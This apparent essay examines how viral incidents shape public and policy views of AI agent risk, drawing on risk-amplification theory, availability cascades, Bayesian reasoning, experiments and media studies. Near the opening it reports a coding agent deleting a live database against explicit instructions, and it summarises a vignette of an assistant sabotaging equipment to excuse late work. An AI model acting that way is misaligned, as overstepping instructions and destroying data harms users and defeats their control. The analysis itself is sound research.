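# How viral single incidents shape public and policy judgments about AI agent risk

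## Two theories of how public alarm about a risk grows

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin described the deletion on X, and within days news outlets in several countries had reported it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or driving a car, with little step-by-step human direction. Most of what agents do never makes the news, so voters and legislators learn how agents fail largely from a few episodes like Lemkin's. Such an episode can alarm people more than the evidence warrants. It can also be the first evidence anyone sees of a real danger. Other failures that are just as serious get almost no attention.

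Social scientists were studying this pattern decades before AI agents existed, mostly in disputes over nuclear power, chemical waste and food. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes set off very large public reactions. They argued that media, groups and institutions can make a risk seem larger, and its consequences wider, than the direct harm would suggest. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described a narrower mechanism in which a belief gains plausibility as more people voice it, which leads still more people to voice it.

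### From the event to the ripples

Kasperson and colleagues take the term "amplification" from communications theory, where it means any strengthening or weakening of a signal between source and receiver. Their account starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak, a report of exposure or the discovery of a polluted site. Few people witness the event, so everyone else depends on signals that pass through "amplification stations": the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and co-workers.

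Each station changes the message before passing it on. It takes in only a fraction of what reaches it, decodes that fraction, draws a conclusion, attaches a value to the conclusion and checks the result against the views of its own circle. A message has several layers that can change separately. In a message about an air pollutant, the amount a plant emits each day is a fact, the claim that the emission threatens health is an inference, and the claim that it exceeds the permitted level is an evaluation. A phrase like "big business" is a symbol, with associations of its own. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or dropping symbols is the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message. Lemkin's story has the same layers, with "the agent deleted a database" as a fact and "the agent went rogue" as a symbol.

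The filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, which worried the public at the time, although it knew that fumes from leaded gasoline were also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water but nothing about the air.

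Kasperson and colleagues expect the effect of a circulating message to depend on how much coverage it gets, how far experts dispute the facts, how dramatically it is told and what symbols it carries. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate. Disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Balanced coverage may not help much, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can undo the effect of frightening ones.

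People then respond by boycotting a product, protesting, suing, or pressing for a law, and others respond to the consequences. Kasperson and colleagues compare the process to a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples reach the direct victims, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry, and sometimes other technologies. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, including consumption of the French cheese. People's responses can also change the physical danger. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a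 reactor.

Attenuation is the reverse process, in which stations weaken the signal, few people respond, and a serious risk gets little attention. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (potent carcinogens) in peanut butter. They treat attenuation as partly useful, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard, but the neglected hazards still do harm. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of deer, which were involved in 500,000 car collisions and about 100 deaths in the United States in 1996, but which most Americans feared far less than industrial waste dumps.

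*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, a separate study, compared 128 hazard events by their physical consequences, media coverage and public perception. It concluded that amplification substantially shapes an event's social and economic impact, and that the amount of amplification varies systematically with features of the risk. These findings are evidence that public alarm is not random, but they don't show that the framework can predict particular reactions. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it ever would, and a framework with this many stations and channels can describe almost any outcome after the fact. The central claim has changed little since. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still started from events that experts rate as minor but that cause strong concern, with low-level radiation as the leading case.

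### Signal value

One part of the framework does make a usable prediction about which events will cause alarm. It comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1987 that people treat accidents as information. An event's signal value is what people think it reveals about a whole technology, apart from the harm it did. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause great concern if the public concludes that nobody properly understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow.

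This idea draws on many surveys in which Slovic and coworkers asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. Dread is high for hazards that people feel they cannot control, that could kill many at once, and whose burdens fall unfairly. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Signal value tends to be highest for hazards that rate high on both, such as nuclear power. AI agents rate high on unfamiliarity. How much dread people feel probably depends on what the agent controls.

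An accident need not push all these perceptions the same way. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, used survey results from just before and just after the 1986 reactor disaster. After the disaster, respondents dreaded nuclear power more, but they also saw its risk as better known and rated it as less severe. The sample was small and the effects were short-term, but the result is a reason to be wary of treating "public alarm" as a single quantity.

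Events other than accidents can also have signal value. Kasperson and colleagues include a regulator's resignation on grounds of conscience, which people may take to mean that the managers are hiding something. They also include an official statement, meant to reassure, that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks. The public may conclude from it that the officials do not care who gets hurt.

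### What comes easily to mind

The second theory starts with how individuals judge frequency. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. They noted that it usually works, because frequent things are easier to remember than rare ones. But other things also make an example easy to recall, so the shortcut can mislead.

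In one of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that it appeared first twice as often as third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, so they seem more common. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the study made no difference.

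News coverage makes some causes of death easier to recall than others, which distorts people's estimates of how common they are. *Availability*, a Read the Sequences essay on the availability heuristic, summarises a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues. Its subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. Sunstein (2005) applies the heuristic to policy in *Precautions against What*. Every precaution creates some hazard of its own, so advice to be cautious doesn't tell people what to do until one risk stands out, often because examples of it come easily to mind. Sunstein thinks availability also helps explain why different nations fear different things.

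### The cascade, with numbers

Kuran and Sunstein combine psychology and economics to explain how alarm about a risk spreads. When people talk about a danger, others recall it more easily and so think it more likely, which gets more people talking. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and divide it into an informational part, in which people change their minds, and a reputational part, in which they change only what they say.

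A simple model shows how the informational part works. Suppose an old waste site is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each resident has one private clue, independent of everyone else's, that is right 70% of the time. Residents give their opinions publicly, in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue. Ames and Barr both have clues that point to danger, and both say "dangerous". Cotton's clue points to safety, but Cotton can work out from their answers that Ames and Barr each had a clue pointing to danger. One of those clues cancels Cotton's own, and the other leaves a 70% chance that the site is dangerous. Cotton therefore does best to say "dangerous", even though the only evidence Cotton has seen first-hand points to safety.

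Douglas speaks next and learns nothing from Cotton, who would have said "dangerous" with either clue. Douglas is therefore in the same position as Cotton, and so is everyone later in the queue. A thousand residents may agree because of two clues. If the site is really safe, both opening clues are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The two clues disagree 42% of the time, and the next pair then starts over. Allowing for those restarts, the chance of eventually settling on the wrong answer is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 101 residents had instead written their clues on slips of paper and counted them, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

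Kuran and Sunstein insist that nobody in this story is being foolish. They also point out, drawing on the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, that a belief based on so little evidence is fragile. After Ames and Barr have spoken, the probability of danger is about 84%. A single published "safe" result from a test that is right 90% of the time cuts it to 38%, however many neighbours have since agreed with them. This assumes the neighbours realise how little evidence that agreement added. Real people also care who is speaking, and a cascade that spreads through one group may not reach another.

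The reputational part does not require anyone to be persuaded. Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that became a national scandal in 1978. They imagine a resident who doubts the danger but endorses the alarm to avoid looking stupid or callous. A newcomer who hears only alarm then becomes sincerely alarmed, but would not have if the doubter had spoken up. As alarm fills public talk, doubts disappear from it, and in time people may stop having them. A single dissenter can matter a good deal. In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, which they cite, a third of subjects misjudged the length of a line when everyone else in the room had been told to give the same wrong answer. When one of the others disagreed with the rest, the error rate fell below 1%.

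Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people or groups who understand this process and publicise selected events to advance a cause. Environmental groups publicise oil spills, and companies that want limits on damages publicise the most absurd jury awards. American suicide hotlines encourage the belief that suicides peak around Christmas, a good season for raising money, although the rate then is no higher than usual. Kuran and Sunstein do not entirely mean the term as an accusation. They think many such entrepreneurs, perhaps most, believe what they say, and they allow that the hotlines' appeals may prevent more deaths than the misleading stories cause.

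More generally, they say, a cascade can break through public apathy about a real problem, but the same pressures can silence people who are right to be worried. Two similar societies with the same evidence may therefore settle on opposite views, as France and the United States did over nuclear power. This makes the size of a public reaction very weak evidence of the size of a risk, whether the reaction is large or small.

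### Slowing the reaction down

Kuran and Sunstein wanted institutions that could withstand a cascade long enough to compare risks. They proposed a congressional committee, with power over both legislation and spending, to rank risks and publicise misplaced priorities. Federal agencies would weigh costs against benefits and submit their evidence to outside reviewers. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House unit that oversees regulation, would gain authority to set priorities, including by directing attention to large risks that the public ignores. Courts would strike down rules whose costs were grossly out of proportion to their benefits. A public Risk Information Site on the web, preferably independent of government, would give the probability of each danger in terms a high-school student could follow, and anonymous polls would show what people privately thought.

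Kuran and Sunstein also gave guarded support to laws against spreading deliberate falsehoods about products, but conceded that such laws might deter people from giving true warnings. Most schemes of this sort seem to me to pass over that danger too easily. A larger weakness is that nearly all the proposals work best when somebody has already measured the risk. Kuran and Sunstein foresaw gaps in the measurements and wanted new tests run at once to fill them. But when a technology changes every few months, the tests may always be out of date, and a committee that waits for a settled estimate will be attenuating the perceived risk in the meantime.

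### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which made the idea prominent, describes problems, proposed solutions and political moods as separate streams that only occasionally meet, so public alarm alone does not produce a law. A disaster can briefly bring the streams together, but Kingdon found that it usually does so only if it confirms an existing worry or a similar event follows. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more narrowly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, is concentrated in one place or community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at almost the same moment. Because of that last condition, officials and companies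 get no head start in deciding how to describe what happened. Kingdon's account also explains why the law that follows a disaster may fit it badly. Often somebody drafted the proposal years earlier, for a different problem, and was waiting for a chance to get it passed.

### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a reaction amplified implies a baseline, and the obvious one is the experts' estimate of the risk. The standard objection to the framework is that using this baseline makes the experts right by definition and reduces the public's reaction to a distortion of their estimate.

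Kasperson and colleagues anticipated this objection and denied that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. The technical definition of risk multiplies the probability of an event by its harm. People also care whether they chose the exposure, who bears it, how bad the worst case is and whether they can trust the managers, and these concerns are hard to dismiss as mistakes. Conventional analysis also leaves out real harms such as lost sales, new regulation and broken trust, so on this view amplification can correct the technical estimate.

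This is a good reply, but it goes too far. Without any baseline, "amplified" and "attenuated" would mean nothing, and Kasperson and colleagues clearly assume one when they call radon a well-documented hazard that gets too little interest. Kuran and Sunstein's approach is more workable. They would give scientists some deference on purely factual questions and let the public judge which risks are worse to live with, provided people have thought about it with the facts in front of them. Expert estimates also depend on models and assumptions, and in a young field they may rest on very little. So the fairest standard for judging a public reaction is probably the evidence available to anyone at the time, rather than what experts believed. Evidence can refute the claim that agents delete databases every day, but not the view that even one such deletion is intolerable.

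### Three ways to be wrong, and one way to be right

People draw three kinds of factual conclusions from an incident, and each can be wrong independently of the others. They can misjudge frequency, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects did with homicide. They can misjudge severity, as some headlines did after Chernobyl when they announced thousands dead. They can also misjudge which other systems the event is evidence about, as customers did when they stopped buying French cheese because of bacteria in Swiss cheese. With AI, this last error usually takes the form of spillover, the transfer of a judgment about one AI system to AI systems in general. Each error can go in either direction. Someone may correctly judge that a failure was grave, but wrongly think it is common and wrongly assume that only one company's product could fail that way.

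A single event can still justify a large change in belief. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after an event equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the event is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a new agent is either sound, with one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, or flawed, with one in 100, and a careful observer thinks there is only a 5% chance that it is flawed. The agent then has a serious failure within its first 100 tasks. The probability of this is about 63% for a flawed agent and about 0.1% for a sound one, so the failure is some 630 times more likely if the agent is flawed. The observer should raise the estimated chance that it is flawed from 5% to 97%.

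Now suppose that users had run the agent ten million times before the story broke. A sound agent would have failed about 100 times by then and a flawed one about 100,000 times. At least one bad failure was almost certain either way, so an observer who hears of one learns almost nothing about which kind of agent it is. The two cases differ in the denominator, the amount of use that incidents must be divided by to get a rate, and viral stories very rarely include it. People also share the most striking failure out of millions of runs, and they would have found one to share whether the agent was sound or flawed.

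The length of the record matters in much the same way. Suppose two systems have each failed once per 10,000 runs. One has failed 1,000 times in ten million runs, so a failure on the next run would barely change its estimated failure rate. The other has failed once in 10,000 runs, so a failure on the next run would double the estimate. The public may therefore be roughly right to react more strongly to an accident in an unfamiliar technology, such as a nuclear reactor, than to a train crash.

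Two other kinds of event justify a large change of mind even when nobody knows how many times agents have been used without incident. One is an event that somebody had confidently ruled out. If a company says that its agent cannot get past a certain safeguard, one well-documented case proves the company wrong, although it doesn't show how often this will happen. The other is an event whose cause investigators can identify and then find elsewhere. If a failure came from a flaw in a model that forty products share, people are right to extend their concern to all forty. People sometimes call an incident of limited harm a warning shot, meaning that they take it as evidence of worse to come, and whether they are right usually depends on whether the incident is one of these two kinds. A government may also have reason to act while the probability of harm is still low, if the possible harm is great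 enough, and that decision can be sound even when the public is wrong about how often such incidents happen.

Studying any incident means answering four questions. What happened, as far as the records and the people involved can establish? How did journalists, companies, officials and users retell it, and what did they add or leave out? What did people infer about the frequency and severity of such incidents and about other systems, and how much of that did the evidence at the time support? What changed afterwards in law, company practice or public opinion?

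## Experiments and media studies on how bad news travels

Psychologists can test in a laboratory how people retell a story about a risk and what they conclude from it. Few of their experiments involve real failures of AI agents. The main experiments on retelling concern an antibacterial chemical, nuclear power and food additives. The experiments on AI mostly use short invented stories, called vignettes, that participants read before answering questions.

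### Passing the story along

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran an experiment resembling the children's game of telephone. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a common antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked, the second did the same with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed the conversations and found 61 pieces of information in them.

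Most of this information disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces, of which 13 reached the second conversation and only three reached the last, all of them distorted. Later speakers added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what one chain mentioned at the start was absent from another, rising to 87% by the tenth position. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. If news of an agent's failure spreads in the same way, two groups may soon be arguing about quite different events.

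The tone of the message lasted better than its content. Moussaïd and colleagues marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. In the curves they fitted to the counts, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. Listeners responded to this tone, and in the researchers' model of the data, they move 45% of the way from their starting opinion to the tone of the conversation. For example, someone who rates the danger at 40 out of 100 and then hears a conversation in which 80% of the non-neutral statements are negative ends up at 58.

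Most participants played up the harms, but some played up the reassuring parts, and people tended to shift the message towards what they already believed. In computer simulations of the process, a neutral message became alarming when it entered a group of worried people and reassuring when it entered a group of unworried people.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the source articles leaned negative. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) reused them in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* and counted 36% of the articles' statements as negative and 9% as positive. Second, because almost nobody had heard of triclosan, Moussaïd and colleagues measured people's starting opinions by asking about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, so the before-and-after comparison is between answers to different questions.

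In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, and had them pass on written messages. The first person in each chain read four documents with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The messages still grew more negative as people passed them on. Over the whole experiment, negative statements made up 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy, compared with 65% for food additives.

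Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity builds up faster for hazards that people dread, but their evidence is thin. The rise along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy and not for food additives, but the two trends did not differ significantly when compared directly. They did find that people wrote more negatively overall about nuclear energy, the dreaded subject.

The same experiment tested whether accurate information helps when it arrives late. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. One participant received only the previous person's message, and another also received the four original documents. Seeing the documents made the next message more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20% compared with 61% in the other branch. But in the nuclear chains, the messages in both branches were still significantly more negative than the first message, and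 Jagiello and Hills could not detect a difference in negativity between the branches.

That null result rests on seven messages in each group, so the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The documents also described the Chernobyl disaster and cancer risks at some length, and nobody told participants that the message they had received was wrong, or why. A clear rebuttal from a company or a journalist might do better. Still, it seems easier to correct the facts of a story than to change the feeling people attach to it. Participants who already knew more about the subject changed their opinions less after reading a negative message.

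### When people pass on reassurance

Popovic and colleagues made half of their participants speak in public and do mental arithmetic before an audience, then had everyone read the triclosan articles and write a message about them. The stressed participants' concern rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 points for the others, and their messages contained a smaller share of negative statements (37% compared with 43%). However, participants who felt more stressed were more concerned and wrote more alarming messages. The bodily stress response and the feeling of stress seem to have had opposite effects, so it is hard to say what effect a frightening news story would have.

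Two network experiments also suggest that bad news does not always spread best. In both, players who might face a disaster could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, published in 2020, reports that safe signals spread faster than danger signals, so false reassurances outpaced true warnings. In a 2022 follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, when a disaster was coming, false safe signals again spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds.

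Players in these games sent simple signals about a danger to their own group, whereas readers of a viral story can describe someone else's misfortune at length without risk to themselves. The games may therefore be a better guide to how a company's staff treat early signs of trouble than to how the public treats a finished story. If so, staff could worry too little about the same failure that the public worries about too much.

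### From one assistant to all of them

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on what people conclude about other agents after hearing that one misbehaved. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant described as either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment so it could blame the damage for its own late work. Its colleagues' work suffered, and many of them were scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do so.

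The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same plot but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. The table gives the average ratings that Manoli and colleagues report for each group, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means more likely to act immorally.

| Group that participants rated | After the ordinary act | After the wrongdoing | Difference |
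|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One assistant's wrongdoing made people think worse of all such assistants, whether human or AI, and the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. When participants judged wider groups, the effect persisted for AIs but nearly vanished for humans. Participants also became less likely to think that AIs deserve moral concern.

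Giving the offending assistant a name may not explain the change, because Manoli and colleagues also widened the groups and asked everyone about both humans and AIs. Any of these three changes could have made a single human seem less typical of humans. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans, whom they know well, as varied, but they did not test this.

"Double standard" is also a slightly misleading name for the result, which was a difference in how far one act changed people's opinion of the whole group. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general. In both experiments, participants on average rated the individual human culprit more harshly than the individual AI, although the paper's discussion of the first experiment says the opposite.

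Some of that difference is reasonable, since people can judge a single case against a much longer record of humans than of AIs, and many AI products share an underlying model. The inference from one AI to others is weaker when it extends to "AIs in general", a category that includes spam filters and route planners.

The assistant in the story also acted with intent, which most software failures lack. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied errors instead. Their 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, described failures by government AI systems in areas such as benefits and law enforcement. People generalised an AI system's failure to other AI systems more broadly than a human official's failure to other officials. Longoni and colleagues also attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans. Their result conflicts somewhat with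 Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, in which judgments of human and chatbot assistants suffered about equally. Perhaps people see personal assistants as much alike, even human ones, because the job is narrow.

### Harsh judges, forgiving judges and slow learners

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a later "one bad apple" experiment by Richardson and colleagues, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

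Journal of Marketing's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that consumers were more forgiving when a marketing algorithm failed than when a human did. This need not contradict the work on spillover, because someone can forgive a company for its algorithm's mistake and still conclude that other algorithms will make the same one.

Evidence on blame is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews an experiment whose vignettes drew on publicised AI failures. When a failure involved a moral violation, participants attributed more wrong to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another experiment in the review, people blamed a human, an organisation and an AI-driven robot about equally. If the first pattern holds for real incidents, a scandal may damage the reputation of AI in general more than that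 of the company responsible.

The closest recent tests, from 2026, are indirect. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, and participants saw its results as they went. People carried their opinions over from one task to the next. Each 10-point increase in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task predicted a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. But within each task, people updated their estimates at only about half the rate implied by Bayes' rule.

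That is the opposite of what algorithm aversion would suggest. The reason may be that participants made 30 decisions each and saw successes as well as failures, whereas a viral story shows only the failure. People who use an agent every day may therefore change their opinion of it slowly after a bad result, while those who only read about it have little other evidence. The experiment tested one AI on several tasks, so it does not show how far distrust spreads between products.

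*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) suggests a possible limit to spillover. Among 219 participants who read about a technician working with AI support, the technician's errors reduced trust in the technician, but there was no detectable loss of trust in the AI or the team. It may therefore matter a great deal whether the first accounts of an incident blame the agent or the person who gave it too much access.

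### Does coverage change minds?

Experimenters decide who reads which story, so they can test whether coverage changes opinion. That effect is much harder to establish outside the laboratory, because journalists also write about what already worries their readers.

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared news and public comment in South Korea from January 2023 to June 2024. They collected 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from Naver, the country's largest news portal, and 68,393 of the most popular comments on them. They used software to group both by topic. The most common topics in the articles were business, robots and semiconductors. Commenters wrote most about short selling of shares, followed by iPhones and Galaxy phones.

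Kim and Jung also scored how closely the wording of each set of texts matched the definitions of 22 AI risks, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Cybersecurity scored highest for the articles, at 0.58, and misuse scored highest for the comments, at 0.51. Job losses were among the top five risks for the comments but not for the articles. They conclude that the news media amplified some risks but had limited influence on public discussion.

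The divergence is real but smaller than this conclusion suggests. Misuse, industry disruption and problems of governance appear in both top-five lists. By Kim and Jung's rule of thumb, a score needs to be at least 0.5 to mean much, and only two of the comments' scores reach that level. They did not compare people's opinions before and after reading, and people who post popular comments are an unusual sample of the public. The study does show that heavy coverage of a technology does not necessarily determine how readers discuss it.

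Sensational events also dominate risk coverage less than one might expect. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) analysed 271,854 risk-related articles from 17 US news outlets between 2000 and July 2021. They counted an event if coverage rose suddenly above its usual seasonal and long-term patterns on at least two days within a month, with at least 15 stories about the event on each of those days. Only 14 events qualified. They accounted for about 3% of the articles and held attention for 40 days on average, although one lasted two days and another 169.

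Technology made up 6% of the coverage and produced only one qualifying event, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Data breaches at Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony drew only moderate attention, though they affected ordinary people far more directly. This suggests that most technology failures that seem enormous for a few days would make up very little of two decades of news. But the data end before AI agents came into wide use and exclude social media, where many stories about agents start.

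Bryce and colleagues also found that one risk can push others out of the news. In 2020, as stories about COVID-19 spread from the health pages into sport, business and politics, coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health fell. This can happen without anyone reassuring the public about the neglected risk. A serious agent failure could likewise go largely unnoticed if it happened in the same week as a war or an election.

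Bryce and colleagues say they did not test how this coverage affected public perceptions. Readers also see different coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that outlets in six countries prioritised different AI risks, and that left- and right-leaning American outlets differed in their priorities and in the politicised language they used. A national average may therefore hide opposite reactions to the same incident.

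A single event can change the views of people who pay attention to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less, much as knowledgeable participants did in Jagiello and Hills's chains. But the audience had chosen to attend, their estimates were already high, and they were responding to an extended discussion, which few readers of a viral post will hear.

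### What to expect of a viral agent failure

Suppose an agent wipes a company's customer records and the story spreads around the world. Most details will probably drop out early, including ones readers need to judge the incident, such as what access the agent had and how often people had used it safely. Moussaïd and colleagues found no kind of information that survived retelling better than the rest, so useful details are unlikely to last longer than others. Readers will probably think somewhat worse of other agents too, especially if the retelling gives the agent a motive. A full account published a week later should correct some errors, but people may stay just as alarmed.

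The size of these effects outside the experiments is much less certain. Manoli and colleagues' participants read one story carefully, passed a comprehension check and gave their ratings immediately. Someone scrolling through the news may see only a headline, mixed in with jokes about it and unrelated stories, and may forget it within days. They may also see the same story fifty times, which no participant in these experiments did. A one-point shift on a seven-point scale could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a real incident, and we can't tell from the experiments how long that effect would last.

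*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of public attitudes to AI and its regulation in the European Union, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. A frightening incident may therefore do little to build support for a new law if people think current rules can deal with it, while a less dramatic incident that exposes a gap in those rules may do more. Even public support may not produce a law, because voters also care about taxes, housing and other issues, and legislators answer to party leaders and lobbyists as well as to voters. Finding out whether alarm leads to legislation despite these pressures requires studying real incidents, and those with the longest records involve nuclear power and food.

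## Three Mile Island and the Alar apple scare

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators missed the leak because their instruments indicated that the valve was closed and they had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core. A gauge on another tank read high, so they thought the system was filling up and cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and began to melt.

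In *Three Mile Island*, NRC historian J. Samuel Walker (2004) recounts that the agency at first thought hardly any fuel had melted. Engineers found strong evidence of melting only in 1985, and by 1988 they estimated that about half the core had melted. Even so, the building kept most of the dangerous material from escaping. The core held some 64 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, and fewer than 20 curies escaped.

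The roughly two million people around Three Mile Island received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, according to the NRC, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Anyone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly the amount residents get each year from natural sources. In May 1979, a team of federal experts projected about one extra fatal cancer among people within 50 miles. A chemist who represented an antinuclear group told Congress that there might be hundreds or thousands of deaths.

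Later studies mostly support the low estimate. In 1990, Maureen Hatch and colleagues, including a prominent critic of nuclear power, found no convincing link between the releases and cancer within ten miles. Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 1997 and concluded that radiation had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer, but Hatch's group disputed this. Evelyn Talbott's team then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. By 1998, the number of cancers among them was almost exactly what the team would have expected without an accident.

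A few researchers still argue for much higher exposures. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry indicating nearly 1,000 mSv exposures* (2020) cites residents' reports of hair loss and vomiting. Its figure is about a thousand times the official maximum, and if many residents had received such doses, Talbott's team would probably have found more cancers. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate the accident, concluded that the main health effect was mental distress.

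### The hydrogen bubble

Some of that distress came from a regulators' mistake. Three days after the accident, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might burn or explode, and told reporters that people within 20 miles might have to leave. But hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and the vessel contained no free oxygen. NRC staff had asked outside experts how bad an explosion would be, but had generally not asked whether oxygen could be present.

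The experts settled the matter by Sunday afternoon, a day after Hendrie's remarks. On Monday, Harold Denton, the NRC's senior official at the site, told reporters he was less worried about an explosion but did not say that experts now thought one inconceivable. When schools near the plant reopened, a first-grade class wrote to thank Denton for "saving hundreds of lives", explaining that "we were afraid the bubble would pop."

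The evidence only partly supports journalists' reputation for whipping up the panic. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, so reporters and readers already had a frightening story in mind. Yet Power Magazine reports that when the Kemeny Commission's staff analysed the first week of major coverage, they found that 60% of the passages with a clear slant were reassuring. The commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) describes a survey of 42 newspapers in which only a few gave a more frightening and misleading impression than the main news suppliers, mostly through headlines, graphics and the choice of material.

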